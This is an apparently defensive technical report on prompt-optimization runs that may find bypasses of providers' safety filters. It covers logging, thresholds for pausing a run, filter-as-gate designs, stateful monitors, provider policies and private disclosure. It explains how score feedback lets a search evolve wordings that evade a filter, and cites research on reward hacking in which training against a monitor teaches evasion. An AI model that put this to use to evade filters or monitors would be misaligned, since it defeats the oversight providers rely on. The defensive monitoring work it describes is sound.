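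Searches aimed mainly at safety can greatly reduce successful attacks. Across 15 combinations of model and application, *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) reports that the success rate of direct attacks fell from 50.9% to 12.6%, while usefulness fell by 3.3 points. GEPA can also be used this way. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), it wrote an addition to the system prompt that was meant to stop attackers from planting false memories in an assistant. The researchers then tested the addition on 100 attacks of a different kind from those used in the search, and on 60 legitimate requests to save something. The assistant handled every legitimate request with both models tested, but 1% of the attacks succeeded with GPT-5.4 and 38% with Kimi K2.5.

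## Monitoring pressure on safety filters

An optimizer may try dozens of wordings that a filter blocks before it reaches one that passes. A test of the finished prompt can miss these blocked attempts, which are a reason to examine that prompt more closely. The team that runs the optimizer and the company that provides the executor or the filter can both watch for them during the run.

The development team knows what the optimization run is for and has the tasks, scores, transcripts and every candidate prompt, so it can work out which change let a previously blocked reply through. But it usually learns only whether a filter blocked a reply, not how close the accepted replies came to being blocked. The model provider has its classifier's scores and can compare requests across weeks and customers. It doesn't receive the team's task scores, though, and 60 versions of one system prompt look much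 the same whether someone is improving a refund assistant or probing the filter.

### What to log for each candidate

For each candidate prompt, the team can record the refusal rate, the filter-block rate, and how much of the score gain comes from tasks that the executor refused or the filter blocked under the original prompt.

Counting refusals takes some care, because error logs miss both the executor's own refusals and the filter's blocks. A developer who uses Anthropic's models may have set up a fallback that sends refused requests to another Claude model. During an optimization run, the fallback would hide the refusal and credit the candidate prompt with another model's answer, so the team should switch it off or record which model replied. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, no text arrives if a streamed reply fails an extra check. A scoring function could mistake this for an empty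 answer.

Refusal and block rates are more informative together. If refusals fall while blocks rise, the executor is probably attempting replies it used to refuse, and the filter is blocking some of them. If both fall and the score jumps, the candidate may have reduced false alarms or found phrasing that evades the policy, and someone has to read the replies to find out which.

### Where a gain comes from

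To attribute a gain, the team sorts the tasks by their outcome under the original prompt and computes what each group contributes:

contribution = (1/n) Σ (new score − original score)

The sum runs over the tasks in the group, and n is the total number of tasks. In the 200-task example, prompt B solved 24 tasks that the executor had refused, which accounts for its entire 12-point gain (24/200). Prompt A's 6-point gain came entirely from tasks that the executor had attempted and got wrong.

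| Prompt | Gain | From refused tasks | From wrong answers | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 points | 0 | 6 | 2% |
| B | 12 points | 12 | 0 | 14% |
| C | 9 points | 9 | 0 | 3% |

A high share doesn't prove that a candidate contains a bypass, since Prompt C, which loosened only the mistaken refusals, also gets all of its gain from refused tasks. But a high share is a reason to run the safety probes on the candidate before the search builds on it, and computing the share requires no extra runs. A low share is even weaker evidence, because it can't reveal a reward hack on tasks that the executor already answered, or loosened refusals in a run where no task drew a refusal.

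The contribution of recovered refusals to a score gain is safer to log in points than as a percentage of the gain, because the percentage can exceed 100. If a candidate prompt recovers 24 refused tasks and breaks 12 others, the recovered tasks add 12 points and the broken ones subtract 6, so the recovered tasks make up 200% of the 6-point net gain. The team also has to store each task's outcome beside its score, because a refusal and a wrong answer both score 0.

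### When to pause a run

The thresholds below are untested proposals for a run about the size of the example. Crossing any one of them would pause the search until a person has looked at the candidate.

- The candidate solves at least ten tasks that the original prompt left refused or blocked, and those tasks supply more than half of its gain.
- The filter blocks at least ten more replies than under the original prompt, and at least twice as many.
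- The candidate's text mentions the filter, moderation, refusals or a policy category.
- A reply that the filter used to block now passes, and a reviewer finds that the rule's author would still object to it. One confirmed case is enough.

The threshold of ten allows for noise. Suppose each of the 30 refused tasks has a 10% chance of getting a correct answer on a rerun with the same prompt. A candidate would then recover eight or more by luck only 0.8% of the time, but the chance of at least one false alarm across 60 candidates would be 37%. A threshold of ten lowers that chance to about 3%. A team with only a handful of refused tasks can't use this rule and would do better to read every recovered reply.

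The wording rule will often stop legitimate candidates, since a good fix for over-refusal has to mention what the executor refused. That seems acceptable because the check takes only a few minutes of reading.

### The filter as score, feedback or gate

A team can include a filter's results in the score, so that blocked replies lose points. The team can also give the results to the optimizer model as feedback, telling it that a reply was blocked and perhaps why. Or the team can use the filter as a final gate after the search has finished and never give the optimizer the results.

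If a filter misses one violating wording in ten and is used only to test a finished prompt, a prompt that produces such wording has a 10% chance of passing. If the filter is instead part of the optimizer's score and the search tries 20 violating wordings, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, assuming independent errors. The optimizer keeps a wording that passes because it avoids the penalty. Feedback speeds this up because the optimizer model can revise the part that caused the block rather than rely on chance variation.

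Wong, Engels and Nanda found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) that training a model against a monitor can suppress the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect, but can also teach the model to escape detection. Their experiments changed a small model's weights, so they give reason to expect the same pressure on prompts but don't show how strong it would be.

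A gate avoids most of this pressure, but some runs then end with nothing to deploy. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened in a related setting, where the optimized prompt was itself the filter: a model's instructions for deciding which inputs to block. In one procedure, GEPA generated 20 prompts from training data, which the researchers then tested on held-out cases. A prompt passed only if the upper confidence limit on its rate of missed attacks was below a target of 10%, 20% or 30%. In four of 12 prompt-injection settings, no prompt passed.

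Another procedure gave the search limited feedback from the held-out cases. If a check agreed with the estimate from the training data, the procedure reported only that they agreed. If not, it returned a rounded figure and used up part of a fixed budget, and the search stopped when the budget ran out. This version found an acceptable prompt in all 12 settings, though not always one more useful than the gate-only prompt. With GPT-4o mini and the 10% target on one dataset, its prompt let through 58% of benign inputs, compared with 84% for the gate-only prompt. Jawad and colleagues also proved that the statistical guarantee survives this limited feedback, but an ordinary filter that reports every block to the optimizer has no such guarantee.

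A gate that tests more candidates needs more probes for each one. As calculated earlier, about 300 probes without a failure put the upper limit on one prompt's failure rate near 1%. To keep the overall chance of a wrong approval at 5% with 20 candidates, each candidate has to pass at 99.75% confidence, which takes about 600 probes without a failure.

A gate also stops working if the team restarts the search after every failure, because each verdict then guides the next attempt. Over 20 attempts, a violating prompt has the same 88% chance of getting through. Using a different filter for the final test helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. In one of Wong and colleagues' experiments, training against one judge cut that judge's accuracy by 43% and the accuracy of three judges not used in the training by 30% to 34%. People should therefore read some of the replies that pass.

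The provider's own filter is harder to keep out of the search because it runs on every request. One workaround is to compare two prompts only on tasks that the filter blocked under neither. If the 30 refusals in the example had been filter blocks, the original and prompt B would each score 140 out of 170 (82%), and prompt A would score 152 (89%), so the optimizer would keep A. Prompt C would also lose its advantage, although its repairs were legitimate. The team also has to limit how many tasks it drops, because a candidate could otherwise look better by triggering the filter on tasks that the other prompt solves.

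Some of the dropped tasks will be false alarms that the provider knowingly accepts. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block requests within a "safety margin", which includes many benign ones. It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. A developer whose work falls inside the margin can apply for adjusted access.

### Detecting a search from a sequence of requests

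A provider that judges each request alone can miss a search for a bypass, because no single request has to look unusual. Researchers had already seen this problem with image classifiers. An attacker who can't see inside a classifier can still find an image that fools it by sending many slightly different versions and observing the answers. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed a "stateful" detector, which remembers past queries and examines them as a sequence, because existing attacks tended to send queries that closely resembled earlier ones. The paper also introduced a general strategy for attacking such detectors.

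Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor of this kind for language models. A standard monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The program then converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns it to a cluster of similar requests from any account. When a cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. Because the program compares each request with clusters rather than with every past request, about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

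The researchers tested the monitor on cyberattacks split across several accounts and hidden in simulated traffic. With ten benign conversations for each harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of the attacks while refusing 2.4% to 3.1% of the benign conversations. A standard monitor, which read each conversation separately, caught 75% and refused 2.7%. With 100 benign conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%, both at a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. The advantage is moderate, and real traffic probably contains a far smaller share of attacks than these tests did.

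During two months of red-teaming, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, although Brown and colleagues had not designed it to do so. The testers had reused variants of the same attempt in different sessions. The monitor was more likely to flag a session when there was related activity in others, but a longer conversation made little difference after the first few thousand tokens. An optimization run consists of many separate sessions with shared wording, so this kind of monitor should be well suited to detecting one if its requests also look suspicious.

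### Honest runs that resemble attacks

Legitimate optimization runs also send many near-identical requests. The online shop's run would repeat the same customer questions under dozens of slightly different system prompts, and a monitor that checks only for similarity couldn't distinguish this from an attack. The monitor in the previous experiment also checks whether requests look suspicious, so it should not flag a run about refunds, but it may flag one for a medical or cybersecurity assistant. Its benign test traffic came from coding agents and web chats, so its false-alarm rate on optimization runs is unknown.

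False alarms add up over a run. If the filter wrongly flags one in 1,000 requests and its errors are independent, a run of 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes the same difficulty in long benign coding sessions, which give a monitor many opportunities for a false alert. In an optimization run, the errors are also correlated, because the optimizer reuses its validation questions. If a question about weedkiller wrongly triggers the filter, the provider may receive it again for every candidate that reaches the validation set. After 30 such candidates, the provider has blocked the same question 30 times with slightly different instructions, which looks very much like someone working on a bypass.

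*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports that monitors wrongly flag refusals. During safety testing, a team that sends harmful probes to check that the executor still declines them could therefore set off alarms even when every reply is safe.

Tracking how scores change over a sequence of queries may help. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) examines attacks on image classifiers, during which the classifier's confidence scores follow a pattern from query to query. On sequences that mixed benign and malicious queries, a detector that used both this pattern and query similarity had a false-positive rate of 0.06, compared with 0.42 for earlier detectors. A language model provider could similarly check whether the filter's suspicion score keeps falling while the requests stay much the same. This trend should not appear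 in an ordinary run on harmless tasks, but it might well appear when an optimizer counts blocked tasks as failures to repair. The provider would then have reason to ask the developer about the run, even if the developer meant no harm.

### Providers' rules and enforcement

The three providers below all prohibit circumvention of their safeguards, but they treat authorized testing differently.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to bypass guardrails intentionally, including by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The word "intentionally" appears not to cover a bypass that an optimizer finds by accident, but the bypass is hard to call accidental once a team has discovered it and still deploys the prompt. The policy allows customers to test the security of systems they own or are authorized to test, and to apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programs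 in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

OpenAI may require written terms for an exception to its bans on circumvention and unsolicited safety testing, and the exception then covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. Under its *Red teaming* guide, users of its testing service may submit only assets they own or have express authorization to test. The shop could submit its own assistant, but it would need express authorization to test OpenAI's filter around it.

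Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans circumventing "abuse protections or safety filters", and gives the example of manipulating a model into breaking Google's policies. Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific work, among other purposes, but the policy doesn't describe how to apply for one.

Providers generally penalize repeated flags rather than a single block. Anthropic's policy says that a block does not in itself indicate a violation, and OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* gives a similar assurance about its notices. If an organization repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds with GPT-5 or later models, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email, and it can cut off access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. For OpenAI's most capable cybersecurity models, *Cybersecurity checks*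 says that the system may sometimes flag legitimate security work, and customers can appeal. Under its *Abuse monitoring* rules for the Gemini API, Google may send a consistently suspicious project to a human reviewer, and it keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days to detect violations. It notifies customers of confirmed violations and may take further measures for repeated ones.

OpenAI can penalize a single end user if the developer attaches a safety identifier, a stable code for each user, to every request. In cybersecurity cases, an organization without identifiers may temporarily lose access altogether. An optimization run has no end user, but giving it its own identifier would probably make its traffic easier to trace and keep it separate from customers' traffic. The team should not spread a run over several accounts to avoid limits, because Anthropic explicitly prohibits using multiple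 accounts to avoid detection or get around guardrails, and a monitor that compares accounts could reasonably flag the run as an attack.

### After a run finds a bypass

When a reviewer confirms a bypass, the team can respond in five steps.

1. Stop the search and any scheduled reruns. Continuing in order to see how well the bypass works would turn an accident into a deliberate attack, which the providers' rules cover much more clearly.
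2. Keep the logs. They should include the candidate and its ancestors, the transcripts, the filter's responses, and the model and software versions. *MAS-Guard* (2026) describes an optimization loop for guardrail prompts that keeps this kind of auditable history of changes and outcomes. Since the logs now contain a working bypass, few people should have access to them.
3. Review the bypass. The reviewer finds the revision in which it first appeared, tests the prompt on the safety probes, and checks whether any version with the same wording has reached customers.
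4. Roll back to the last prompt from before that revision. Removing only the flagged candidate isn't enough, because GEPA may have built others on it. The team should delete all its descendants from the pool and take its transcripts out of the optimizer's feedback.
5. Report the bypass privately to the provider. OpenAI takes such reports through its Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program. Anthropic accepts reports of harmful outputs by email, and it runs a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

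A useful report also explains how the search reached the bypass. Anthropic has published a draft scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The team may not be qualified to judge the first factor, but it can say which optimizer it used, how many candidates the run tried, and whether anyone had asked for a bypass. If a standard tool found the wording in a short run on ordinary tasks, other customers' runs could find it too.
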